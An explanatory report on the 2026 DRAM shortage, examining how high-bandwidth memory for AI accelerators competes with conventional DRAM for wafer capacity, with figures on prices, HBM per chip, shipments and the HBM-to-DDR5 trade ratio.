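# How high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators crowded out conventional DRAM in the 2026 shortage

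## DRAM, high-bandwidth memory and the shortage reported in February 2026

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the fast working memory of computers, phones, cars and almost anything else with a processor. In 2026 the world ran short of it. Prices of conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter, and companies including Apple and Tesla warned of trouble ahead. The usual explanation, given by CSIS in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, is that the three big memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, moved production towards high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI data centres, so makers of phones, laptops and cars had to compete for what was left. HBM is a kind of DRAM that sits beside the processors that run AI.

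Much of this explanation is right, but it usually relies in part on HBM being more profitable than ordinary DRAM. That can explain how the shortage began but not why it lasted, because from the first quarter of 2026 ordinary DRAM earned its makers more per wafer of silicon than HBM did.

### Cells, dies and wafers

A DRAM chip stores each bit, a single 0 or 1, as electric charge in a cell of one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor holds the charge and the transistor controls access to it. Capacitors leak, so a refresh circuit has to read and rewrite every cell every few milliseconds (hence "dynamic"), and the contents are lost when the power goes off. *Total Recall* (Naji and Bilbao, 2026), a primer for investors from the bank William Blair, compares DRAM with static memory, which uses six transistors per bit. Static memory is faster and needs no refreshing, but DRAM fits four to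 six times as many bits into the same area, so processors have a few megabytes of static memory on board and rely on gigabytes of DRAM outside. Phones store photographs in NAND flash, a different type of memory that keeps its contents without power.

Memory makers build these cells by the billion on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies. Most people use the word "chip" to mean a die in its protective package. The factory, or fab, builds the circuits in a cleanroom, a dust-free hall full of expensive machines. Testing, cutting and packaging come afterwards. The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month.

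The amount of memory a wafer yields depends on how many bits fit into each square millimetre. This density rises with each generation of manufacturing process, and Naji and Bilbao credit it with the fall in DRAM prices over the past decade. The industry's bit supply, the total memory capacity it produces, can therefore grow without any increase in the number of wafers, or shrink if the same wafers go to a product that yields fewer bits.

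Conventional DRAM here means all DRAM other than HBM. DDR5, on the market since 2020, is the main memory of new PCs and servers. Its predecessor, DDR4, came out in 2014 and is still in many machines; Naji and Bilbao cite a forecast by the research firm IDC that DDR5 would make up only 58% of shipments, measured in bits, in 2025. Both usually come as modules, small circuit boards that plug into the computer. The server version, the RDIMM, has an extra chip that re-times the processor's signals and sends them on at full strength. LPDDR5X is a low-power type used in premium phones and very thin laptops, according to Altium's *How AI Broke the Memory Market*. GDDR7 is used with graphics processors.

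AI hardware also uses conventional DRAM. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) lists LPDDR5X and high-capacity RDIMMs alongside HBM among the products in demand for AI servers. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors, has designed one chip, the Rubin CPX, around GDDR7.

### The HBM stack

HBM uses the same kind of memory cell as conventional DRAM but stacks the dies. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes a stack of eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, and SK Hynix has since shown stacks of sixteen. The base die contains logic circuits but no main memory. It manages the electrical connections and passes signals up and down the stack. The dies connect through thousands of tiny vertical holes filled with metal, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). Every die except the top one needs TSVs to pass power and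 data to the die above.

The finished stack sits beside the processor, inside the same package. In the HBM3E generation, which Nvidia's Blackwell processors use, more than a thousand wires connect the two. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that fine and close together, so the processor and memory sit on a shared interposer, a layer of dense wiring. Memory can occupy only two of the processor's four sides because the other two carry traffic to the rest of the system, so the obvious way to add capacity is to make the stacks taller.

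HBM is designed for bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor in a second. It sends a great many signals at once, over a data path sixteen times as wide as a traditional DDR channel, though each signal is not especially fast. Naji and Bilbao put the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack at about 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second and that of one DDR5 module at roughly 50 to 100 gigabytes. The upper figure for DDR5 looks too high, because the speeds in their own table (64 bits at a time, 4.8 to 8.4 billion times a second) work out at about 38 to 67 gigabytes. Either way, one stack has the bandwidth of at least a dozen modules, and probably of twenty or more.

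AI needs the bandwidth because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each new token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, along with a running record of the conversation so far. It does comparatively little arithmetic on each number it fetches. If a small model has 20 gigabytes of weights, one HBM3E stack can supply them about sixty times a second, which limits a single conversation to about sixty tokens a second. One DDR5 module, even at the generous figures, could manage between two and a half and five. Real systems use many stacks or modules side by side, but the proportion stays the same, and Patel and colleagues conclude that memory bandwidth rather than computing power limits most such work.

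Naji and Bilbao estimate that every two years over two decades, computing power has tripled while DRAM bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. A processor waiting for data sits idle, and AI processors are too expensive to leave idle, so their buyers will pay a good deal for HBM.

### Three makers and one pool of capacity

Very few companies can supply either kind of memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6% respectively), according to figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). CSIS puts the three firms' share of supply at 95%, which seems too high for 2026 because the Chinese maker CXMT alone had 9.5% of revenue in the second quarter. Revenue shares may differ from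 shares of wafers or bits in a year of sharp price changes.

HBM and DDR5 are made on the same production lines, as S&P Global (2026) pointed out in January, so making more of one tightens the supply of the other. Converting a line from DDR5 to HBM takes extra equipment, mostly to etch and fill the vertical holes and to put solder bumps on both faces of the wafer. Patel and colleagues identify the tools for the holes as the main bottleneck. An HBM die also has its own design, and a maker can't sell it as DDR5 if demand shifts, so the maker has to decide how to divide its wafers between the two products before the wafers are finished.

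### Contract and spot prices

Most DRAM is sold under contract. The contract price is the price that a memory maker and a large buyer, such as a PC or phone company, agree on for a given quantity over a given period. The spot price is the day-to-day price of chips sold outside such agreements. The spot market accounts for only 5% to 10% of output, according to the *FAQ* of DRAMeXchange, the TrendForce division whose price quotations much of the industry follows. The main buyers on the spot market are firms that assemble memory modules, and brokers handle part of the trade.

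Spot prices change sooner and by more than contract prices. When memory is scarce, they are normally higher than contract prices, and when makers are clearing unsold stock, they fall lower, sometimes below cost. The spot price does not represent memory prices in general, because spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) reports that weak retail sales pulled spot prices down in March 2026 while contract prices kept rising.

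The weakness of contract prices is that they are secret. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* explains that its staff question buyers and makers and publish only a high, a low and an average, monthly for PC and server memory and quarterly for phone memory. The figures exclude special deals with a few strategic customers. The largest cloud companies may well be among those customers, so what they pay could differ from the published average.

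How often contracts reset also matters. Conventional DRAM usually reprices every quarter. Wccftech describes the normal arrangement as a yearly supply agreement with quarterly price reviews, while Tom's Hardware reports that buyers fixed prices for six to twelve months until the shortage let makers insist on shorter terms. HBM reprices less often. Micron had allocated its entire 2026 HBM supply before the end of 2025, according to a June summary from S&P Global (2026). HBM prices therefore rise more slowly in a rising market. TrendForce found that Samsung's average DRAM price rose about 40% in the last quarter of 2025, while SK Hynix's rose by a mid-twenties percentage because SK Hynix sold proportionally more HBM, whose contract prices move less.

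### What Bloomberg reported

Takashi Mochizuki's *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (2026), published by Bloomberg in mid-February, reported that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large corporations had signalled since the start of the year that a DRAM shortage would constrain production. Tim Cook expected it to reduce the iPhone's profit margin. Elon Musk said that Tesla would have to "hit the chip wall or make a fab". Lenovo's chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, saw a structural imbalance that would last at least through the year. Cisco blamed memory in part for a weak profit forecast that led to its worst share loss in nearly four years. Micron called the bottleneck "unprecedented", as its operations chief, Manish Bhatia, had in a January interview carried in The Star's *AI boom deepens global memory crunch* (2026).

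The buyers' complaints are stronger evidence of a real shortage than the sellers' statements. Micron sells memory, and Lam Research, whose chief executive also appears in the article, sells the machines that make it, so both benefit when customers expect a long shortage. Cisco, which buys memory, had nothing to gain from telling investors that its costs were out of control.

The article reported a 75% rise in the price of "one type of DRAM" between December and January. Mochizuki did not name the type or say whether this was a spot or a contract price, so the figure is hard to check, but it is consistent with other reports. On 2 February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast for conventional DRAM contract prices to an increase of 90% to 95% in a single quarter. Three days later, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90 From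 Q4 2025* (2026) reported the contract price of a 64-gigabyte server module rising from $450 to more than $900.

Mochizuki cited an estimate by GF Securities, a Chinese broker, that DRAM supply fell short of demand by 4%, and added that the true gap was probably bigger because some industries held little stock. Even a gap twice that size would be small compared with a doubling of price. Buyers must either have found it very hard to do with less or have been buying ahead of need. The article contains signs of early buying. A PC builder described a "stampede" for stock after Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial, and an analyst at Counterpoint saw panic buying among carmakers.

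As for the cause, Mochizuki blamed the construction of AI data centres and described the makers' preference for HBM as a matter of "simple math". Written out in full, with one step that the article leaves unstated, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI processors need a great deal of memory, and more of it every year.
2. A gigabyte of HBM uses up more wafers than a gigabyte of conventional DRAM.
3. HBM earns its makers more, so they give it the wafers.
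4. New factories take years to build, so conventional DRAM runs short.

AI processors clearly need a lot of memory, and the article quotes a TrendForce forecast that HBM demand will grow 70% in 2026. The article does not state that HBM uses more wafer area per bit than conventional DRAM, which its argument also depends on. Micron puts the ratio at more than three to one. The claim that HBM is more profitable is less certain. Mochizuki wrote that HBM yields better margins "during normal times", but memory was in short supply in February 2026. Analysts' forecasts that S&P Global collected in January already showed Samsung's revenue per bit of conventional DRAM rising 116% over the year, with much smaller gains for HBM.

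HBM would take 23% of DRAM wafers in 2026, up from 19% the year before, according to a TrendForce estimate in Mochizuki's article. The same article says the three makers had diverted the bulk of their manufacturing to HBM. That may be fair for SK Hynix, which by Naji and Bilbao's account gives HBM more than half its wafers, but it cannot be true of the industry. Whether a shift of four percentage points could cause a shortage this large depends on how much the remaining wafers yielded and who else was bidding for them. Buyers of general-purpose server memory, which is conventional DRAM, appear to have been among those bidders, since Counterpoint's February figures show that this memory was the main driver of the price surge.

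## How much memory AI accelerators take

Explanations of the shortage usually start with the amount of memory used by AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. That amount has risen since 2024 because most new chips carry more HBM than the ones they replaced, and their designers ship more of them. In 2026, though, Nvidia's new chip had no more HBM than its predecessor, and by August the company was testing a successor with less.

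### HBM on each chip

In the table below, the memory capacities of the Hopper and Blackwell chips come from *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates chip production. Rubin's capacity comes from Nvidia's specification.

| Nvidia chip | Family | HBM per chip | Change from the chip above |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | 80 GB | |
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | +76% |
| B200 | Blackwell | 192 GB | +36% |
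| B300 | Blackwell | 288 GB | +50% |
| Rubin | Rubin | 288 GB | none |

A B300 has 3.6 times the HBM of an H100. Rubin uses a newer generation, HBM4, to increase speed rather than capacity. Its memory bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes a second per chip, compared with 8 for the first Blackwells. The average Nvidia chip should still hold more memory in 2026 than in 2025, because the B300 had reached only 63% of unit sales by the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

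AMD's MI355X, a direct rival to Nvidia's chips, has 288 GB, the same as the B300. The accelerators that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, known as ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), started with less. Amazon's Trainium2 has 96 GB and Google's TPU v7 has 192 GB. In June, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecast that ASICs would go from 96 or 192 GB to 216 or 288 GB during 2026, and that these upgrades would be the main source of growth in HBM demand that year. Nvidia would add to demand mostly by shipping more chips.

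Nvidia has repeatedly scaled back its plans for its next chip, Rubin Ultra. The company first promised up to a terabyte of HBM per GPU, according to a Korean news report by Kwon (2026), *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*. That version was to have four processor dies in one package. At the end of June, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, reported that Nvidia had dropped that design over manufacturing concerns. By then, TrendForce expected 384 GB. If that figure is for a two-die chip, memory per die falls only from about 256 GB to 192 GB, and most of the drop comes from halving the number of dies counted as one GPU.

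The later cuts have more to do with the shortage. *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (TrendForce, 2026), published in August, reports that Nvidia had started to consider stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, and the existing HBM4 instead of the planned HBM4E. TrendForce's reasons are that memory makers will not have enough wafers to spare for HBM in 2027, and that nobody yet knows when twelve-high HBM4E will pass its tests or how many good stacks the makers will get. Kwon, relaying a story from The Information, mentions samples with 192 GB and 256 GB. Those sizes are consistent with eight-die stacks, since removing a third of the dies turns 384 GB into 256 GB and Rubin's 288 GB into 192 GB. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia was leaning towards eight. Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027,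 may therefore carry less memory than Rubin.

This would not necessarily reduce how much HBM Nvidia buys in total. TrendForce describes a trade-off between the memory on each GPU and the number of GPUs Nvidia can ship. The same supply of memory dies is enough for 50% more GPUs with eight-high stacks than with twelve-high ones.

### A rack, a few hundred PCs and a thousand phones

Mochizuki wrote in Bloomberg that an Nvidia Blackwell chip with 192 GB has six times as much memory as a powerful PC would need. An NVL72, a whole rack of 72 Blackwell chips, has 13.4 terabytes, which Mochizuki compared to the memory in a thousand high-end phones or a few hundred well-equipped PCs. People who cite the article often mistakenly claim that a single Nvidia chip needs as much memory as hundreds of PCs or thousands of phones.

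The arithmetic is correct. One chip's 192 GB is enough for six PCs with 32 GB each or sixteen phones with 12 GB each. The 13.4 terabytes is enough for about 420 of those PCs or 1,100 of those phones, or for about 840 phones with 16 GB each. The misquotation is therefore off by a factor of about seventy.

(Seventy-two chips of 192 GB would actually make 13.8 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 186 GB of usable memory per chip, and 72 times that is 13.4.)

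The comparison leaves out more than half of the memory in the rack. Besides the 72 accelerators, an NVL72 has 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and prepare data, and these have their own memory. Nvidia's specification for the GB200 version lists 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X for them. Nvidia publishes the same split for the GB300 and Vera Rubin versions:

| Rack | HBM on the 72 accelerators | LPDDR5X on the 36 CPUs |
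|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | 17 TB |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 17 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | up to 54 TB |

This memory is conventional DRAM, so Nvidia and phone makers compete for the same product. The 17 terabytes in a GB200 rack would supply another 1,400 premium phones with 12 GB each. None of this memory is DDR5. Servers that pair accelerators with Intel or AMD CPUs usually have DDR5 modules, but these serve the CPUs and are not part of the accelerator.

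From the GB200 rack to the Vera Rubin rack, HBM rises by about half and the maximum LPDDR5X more than triples. Nvidia may not reach that maximum. TrendForce reported in August that Nvidia had decided to halve the CPU memory on its Vera Rubin boards because it expected LPDDR5X to stay scarce through 2027. That would leave about 27 terabytes of LPDDR5X per rack, still more than the HBM.

Nvidia also says that a 100-megawatt data centre would hold 40,000 Rubin chips, with 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) of HBM and up to 30 petabytes of LPDDR5X. The HBM is equivalent to the memory in a million phones with 12 GB each, and the LPDDR5X to the memory in up to 2.5 million. A good part of AI's memory demand is therefore for conventional DRAM, and would be even if memory makers had not shifted any wafers to HBM.

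### Shipments and the 70% forecast

Chip designers seldom publish unit sales, so most shipment figures are estimates based on revenue. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold about 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, which Epoch AI uses to check its own estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's quarterly Trainium2 volumes rose from 210,000 to 335,000 during 2025, for a total of nearly 1.1 million. At 96 GB each, those chips used roughly 100 petabytes of HBM. The estimates for Google are much less certain. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

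TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (30 October 2025) forecast that HBM consumption would grow more than 70% in 2026. Consumption here means the HBM that goes into AI chips, rather than the memory makers' output. TrendForce put growth in 2025 at more than 130%. If both figures are right, AI chips will use about four times as much HBM in 2026 as they did in 2024.

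Growth in the number of servers explains only a small part of this growth. TrendForce expected AI server shipments to grow by about 24% in 2025 and by more than 20% in 2026, so HBM per server must have risen by about 85% in 2025 and should rise by about another 40% in 2026. Larger capacities per chip explain some of that rise, and servers with more chips may explain the rest.

Epoch AI's figures give some independent support for the 2025 number. It estimates that the HBM in chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $12.1 billion in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025, a rise of 160%. TrendForce puts the 2025 increase in HBM3E prices at 5% to 10%, and buyers were also moving to newer and probably more expensive generations, so a volume increase of around 130% is plausible.

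Total HBM sales grew much less, from about $18 billion to $35 billion. The main reason seems to be that Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in late 2024, before US export controls took effect that December. Samsung alone may have sent them 7 million stacks in the final month. In 2025 most of that demand disappeared, and the American designers took up the supply. Some of the growth in accelerators' HBM use therefore required no extra production and took no wafers from conventional DRAM.

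There is also reason to doubt that HBM supply grew by 70% in 2026. TrendForce's June analysis gives no new growth rate for the year, but it estimates that HBM would go from about 8% of the three big makers' DRAM bit supply at the end of 2025 to 9% at the end of 2026. For HBM to grow 70% while its share rose so little, their total DRAM output would have to grow by about 50%. Even with the largest change in share that rounding could hide, output would have to grow by about a third, which is hard to believe during a shortage. Year-end shares and annual consumption are not quite comparable, and chips can use HBM bought earlier. Still, the 70% looks more like growth in chip designers' demand than in memory makers' deliveries.

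TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. The 70% for 2026 measures growth in demand, not shipments, so the lower figure for 2027 doesn't show that demand is slowing. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* covers only custom chips and starts from their low base in 2024. Google's TPU accounts for the largest part of that growth. Counterpoint expects memory per chip to rise almost fivefold over the period, which implies about seven times as many chips.

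Few published totals are in gigabytes, but the 2025 total can be roughly estimated from prices. Epoch AI uses a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2e, an older generation. At that price, $35 billion buys 2.3 to 2.9 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Newer HBM presumably cost more, so the real amount was probably lower, perhaps around 2 exabytes. In December 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times projected that cloud companies could use 3 exabytes of high-speed memory in 2026, according to TrendForce's summary, *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). That total seems to include the GDDR7 on cheaper accelerators as well as HBM. If HBM consumption was near 2 exabytes in 2025 and grew by 70%, HBM alone would pass 3 exabytes, so the projection may be low.

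### Epoch AI's estimates of bandwidth and cost

In its best-known figure for HBM shipped, Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that the total has grown 4.1-fold a year. It multiplied each quarter's estimated shipments from five designers (Huawei and the four American ones) by the bandwidth of each chip. Hopper shipments were hard to estimate because Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together. Epoch AI modelled the changeover from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve fitted to six public data points, including Huang's figure of 4 million.

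Memory bandwidth is a fair measure of how much AI work the world's chips can do, but it doesn't reliably show how much DRAM they contain. Nvidia's GB300 rack has about 50% more HBM than the GB200 rack but the same bandwidth. The Vera Rubin rack has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the GB300 but nearly the same amount of HBM. A fourfold annual rise in bandwidth therefore does not mean that memory makers had to produce four times as much HBM.

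The dollar estimates are more useful here. Epoch AI estimated each designer's HBM use by multiplying the number of chips by the gigabytes on each and the price per gigabyte, then adding an allowance for memory lost when packaging fails. It counted the HBM when it went into the package, about eight weeks before the finished chip was sold, and added the HBM in chips that Nvidia and AMD had built but not yet sold. For total supply, it used Micron's estimates of HBM market size, with a quarterly pattern inferred from the makers' revenues and market shares.

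On this basis, the four American designers took about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and about 90% in 2025. Nvidia's share rose from 46% to 69%, close to TrendForce's 2025 estimate of 68%. In the last quarter of 2025 the four took 97%, though that figure depends heavily on guesses about what was in Nvidia's inventory. Before 2025, a shortage of capacity for packaging processors and HBM together had limited accelerator production. The four designers were using nearly all of that capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and HBM became the tighter limit.

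HBM has also become the largest cost in making an accelerator. Epoch AI divided the component cost of each chip into HBM, processor dies, packaging and everything else, and weighted the results by production. HBM's share rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

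If only the HBM costs are uncertain, HBM's share of cost ranges from 48% to 56% in the early 2024 quarter and from 60% to 67% in the late 2025 quarter. If all the costs are uncertain and their errors all push the share in the same direction, the ranges widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%. These wider ranges overlap, but the share could have stayed flat or fallen only if Epoch AI set HBM's relative cost too low for early 2024, too high for late 2025, or both.

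The 63% is a share of component costs, and Nvidia's customers pay far more than those costs for a finished chip. Epoch AI also leaves out the CPUs, networking and cooling that surround the accelerators, so the figure excludes the LPDDR5X in an NVL72. The data stop at the end of 2025, before the steepest rises in memory prices. With HBM at 63% of component costs, a 50% increase in its price would raise the cost of building an accelerator by almost a third, which gives Nvidia a strong reason to try eight-high stacks.

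## Why a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times the wafers of DDR5

A wafer produces fewer gigabytes of HBM than of DDR5, so a memory maker that moves wafers to HBM loses more gigabytes of DDR5 than it gains of HBM. Published estimates of the loss range from a little under two to four gigabytes of DDR5 for each gigabyte of HBM. Micron's estimate is three, which many accounts of the shortage repeat as settled. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different die sizes and production losses, and because HBM has changed.

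### Defining the trade ratio

The trade ratio, as the industry calls it, is the number of DDR5 bits per wafer that pass final testing, divided by the same figure for HBM. At a ratio of three, the 288 GB of HBM on one Nvidia B300 or Rubin chip uses as much wafer capacity as 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 27 PCs with 32 GB each. At a ratio of two, it would be enough for 18 PCs, and at four, 36.

The ratio is the product of three factors:

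Trade ratio = (area per HBM bit ÷ area per DDR5 bit) × (DDR5 yield ÷ HBM yield) × base-die allowance

Yield is the share of dies that end up in working products. The base-die allowance accounts for the die at the bottom of each stack, which holds no main memory. If that die is made on a DRAM line, a stack with twelve memory dies uses the wafer area of thirteen, so the allowance is 13/12, or about 1.08. If it is made at a logic foundry, a factory that makes processors and similar chips, it uses no DRAM wafers, so the allowance is 1.

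Manufacturing losses that affect HBM and DDR5 equally don't change the ratio of wafers they need per gigabyte. *ISSCC 2026*, a review of a chip-design conference (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), reports that only around half the dies from Samsung's newest process worked in 2025. DDR5 made on the same process would also have a low yield, so this doesn't by itself change the ratio.

The wafer ratio depends on which process generation each product uses. Memory makers label successive generations 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, while Micron uses Greek letters, so its 1-beta and 1-gamma roughly match 1b and 1c. In Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), the chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave a ratio of about three for HBM3E and DDR5 "in the same technology node", meaning the same process generation. Comparing HBM on an older process with DDR5 on a newer one would give a higher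 figure.

### Fewer bits on each die

An HBM die needs room for vertical connections (TSVs) and a much wider interface, while a DDR5 die can use most of that room for memory cells. Patel and colleagues compared two SK Hynix products and found that a DDR4 die held 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, 85% more than the 0.16 on an HBM3 die. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 2.6 terabytes at the DDR4 density and 1.4 terabytes at the HBM3 density, before any losses.

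Some of the vias carry power rather than data. Refreshing the cells draws a lot of current, all of which flows up through the stack. For HBM3E, SK Hynix spread power vias all around the die instead of keeping them in two banks, which increased the number of TSVs almost sixfold and cut the voltage lost on one supply line by up to 75%.

In March 2024, TrendForce reported a much smaller difference in die size, with an HBM die generally 35% to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity and process (TrendForce, 2024). Patel and colleagues' figures deserve more weight because they are for named products, but they come from one maker and an older generation, and they use DDR4 as the comparison. A DDR5 die has error-correction circuits that DDR4 lacks, so the gap between HBM3 and DDR5 was probably somewhat less than 85%.

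The gap is wider for HBM4. *NOVA* (Jung, Min and Kim, 2026), a design study from the South Korean university KAIST, gives the area of an HBM4 die as 140.8 square millimetres. Samsung's twelve-high HBM4 stack holds 36 GB, which is 24 gigabits per die, or about 0.17 gigabits per square millimetre. HBM density has therefore barely increased since HBM3, while conventional DRAM has become considerably denser. Ahmad and colleagues list LPDDR5X on the 1b process at 0.447, 2.6 times the density of HBM4. Even GDDR7, which gives up density for speed, reaches 0.412 on SK Hynix's 1c process.

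Micron's figures support the HBM4 die size of 140.8 square millimetres. At Hot Chips in August 2026, Micron showed a package of GPUs and eight twelve-high HBM4 stacks with more than 12,000 square millimetres of silicon, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Ninety-six dies of that size (eight stacks of twelve) total about 13,500 square millimetres.

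### From wafer to stack

The same machines build the memory cells and wiring on HBM and DDR5 wafers. On an HBM wafer, etching machines then cut holes for the TSVs, and other machines line the holes and fill them with metal. The holes don't yet reach the back of the wafer, so the maker glues it to a second wafer for support, grinds away most of the HBM wafer's thickness and etches its back until the metal shows. Solder bumps go on both faces, or on only one face for wafers that supply the top die of each stack.

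The dies have to be ground very thin. A finished HBM3E stack can be at most 720 micrometres tall, which is less than the 775 micrometre thickness of one ordinary wafer. That leaves an average of about 55 micrometres for each of the twelve memory dies and the base die, including the solder between them. Most get less, because the top die has to be thick enough to survive later handling. Such thin dies warp and break easily.

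Patel and colleagues think the wafer stage contributes more to HBM's low yield than stacking does, although explanations usually concentrate on stacking. This is a little surprising because HBM doesn't need especially fast signals. They trace the problem to the TSVs, which have to deliver enough power to every layer while the stack stays within its speed, power and heat limits.

Makers test the dies before stacking them. If 90% of dies worked and makers stacked them without testing, only 28% of twelve-high stacks would have no bad dies.

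The makers then stack the surviving dies on the base die. SK Hynix melts the solder joints of the whole stack in one batch and fills the gaps with resin in a single step. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies, then heat and press each layer in turn. Pressing holds warped dies flat, but it is slower and can damage the bumps. Both methods require placing the dies with an accuracy of a few micrometres or better, because the TSVs are only about 40 micrometres apart.

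A stack works only if every joint works. If each layer bonds successfully with probability *p*, and the layers fail independently, a stack of *n* memory dies on a base die succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*:

| Memory dies in the stack | Each bond succeeds 99% of the time | Each bond succeeds 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 85% |
| 12 | 89% | 78% |
| 16 | 85% | 72% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% |

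Patel and colleagues use the same formula and give 87% for twelve layers at 99%, but the correct result is 89%. If one more bond in a hundred fails, a maker therefore loses about a tenth of its twelve-high stacks. Each failed stack can also waste a dozen good dies. The formula probably overestimates the yield of tall stacks, since a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer can add up over several.

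TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM's yield, including packaging, was 20% to 30% below DDR5's. For stacking alone to cause that loss in an eight-high stack, about 3% to 4% of bonds would have to fail. If only 1% failed, stacking would account for just 8 points of the loss, and the rest would have to come from the wafer stage.

Repair recovers some of the losses. Micron's *HBM3E product brief* lists permanent and temporary repair of memory cells, along with on-die error correction, so a die or stack with a few faulty cells need not be scrapped. These features cannot fix a cracked die or a missing solder joint. Better testing helps in the longer term. The base die of Samsung's HBM4 contains a test engine that can issue the same commands as a real system, at full speed, whereas the HBM3E version could run only a small set of fixed patterns. Ahmad and colleagues expect engineers to find faults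 earlier and raise yields as a result.

The memory maker or its contractor tests the finished stack as a unit before sending it to the company that mounts it beside a processor (Webb, *Five Fun HBM Facts*). Losses after that point don't count in the trade ratio, but memory makers test more strictly beforehand to avoid them. Micron's speaker at Hot Chips warned that one unreliable DRAM die puts the whole package at risk, according to a newsletter's notes on the talks (Fireside Alpha, *Hot Chips ‘26*, 2026). Micron also cited data from Meta in which HBM failures caused about 17% of the unplanned interruptions in training Llama 3 (TrendForce, *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens*, 2026).

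HBM also takes 1.5 to 2 months longer to make than DDR5, according to TrendForce, which put the time from starting a wafer to finishing a stack at more than two quarters. When a maker converts a line from DDR5 to HBM, its DDR5 output therefore falls before the HBM arrives. During a fast expansion, the market temporarily has less memory than the trade ratio alone would suggest.

### Where the base die comes from

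Through HBM3E, makers built the base die on a DRAM process, like the memory dies above it, so it also took up DRAM wafer area. If the base die was as large as a memory die, it added about 8% to the wafer area needed for a twelve-high stack and 12.5% for an eight-high one.

For HBM4, Samsung makes the base die on a 4-nanometre logic process at its own foundry, and SK Hynix buys its own from TSMC. These dies no longer use DRAM wafers, which lowers the trade ratio slightly. Micron designs and manufactures its HBM4 base die in-house, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), but will move this work to TSMC for the next generation, HBM4E.

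### The published ratios

Most published figures of about three come from Micron. Mehrotra cited the ratio in March 2024, according to AnandTech's *Micron Sells Out Entire HBM3E Supply for 2024, Most of 2025* (2024). On the December 2025 earnings call, Mehrotra put it at 3 to 1 and added that it "only increases with future generations of HBM". Manish Bhatia put it at more than three in May 2026, according to Otto's *Micron* (2026). In August, Sumit Sadana, another Micron executive, gave 3 to 1 for HBM3E and nearly 4 to 1 by HBM4E, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026).

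The figure given at Hot Chips later that month was again about three. ServeTheHome's account specifies that it applied to HBM3E. TrendForce's news item omits this and gives the figure right after describing an HBM4 package, so a reader could easily mistake it for the HBM4 ratio.

Outside Micron, the estimates vary more. According to TrendForce's December 2025 summary, Commercial Times cited unnamed industry experts who said HBM takes 4 times the production capacity of standard DRAM and GDDR7 takes 1.7 times, but it gave no method. The GDDR7 figure looks a little high, since Ahmad and colleagues put GDDR7's density at around 70% of LPDDR5X's, which implies a ratio of about 1.4 from area alone. Webb's figure of 3.5 to 4 for HBM3 is sometimes quoted alongside these estimates, but it compares cost per bit, including stacking and testing, rather than the number of wafers.

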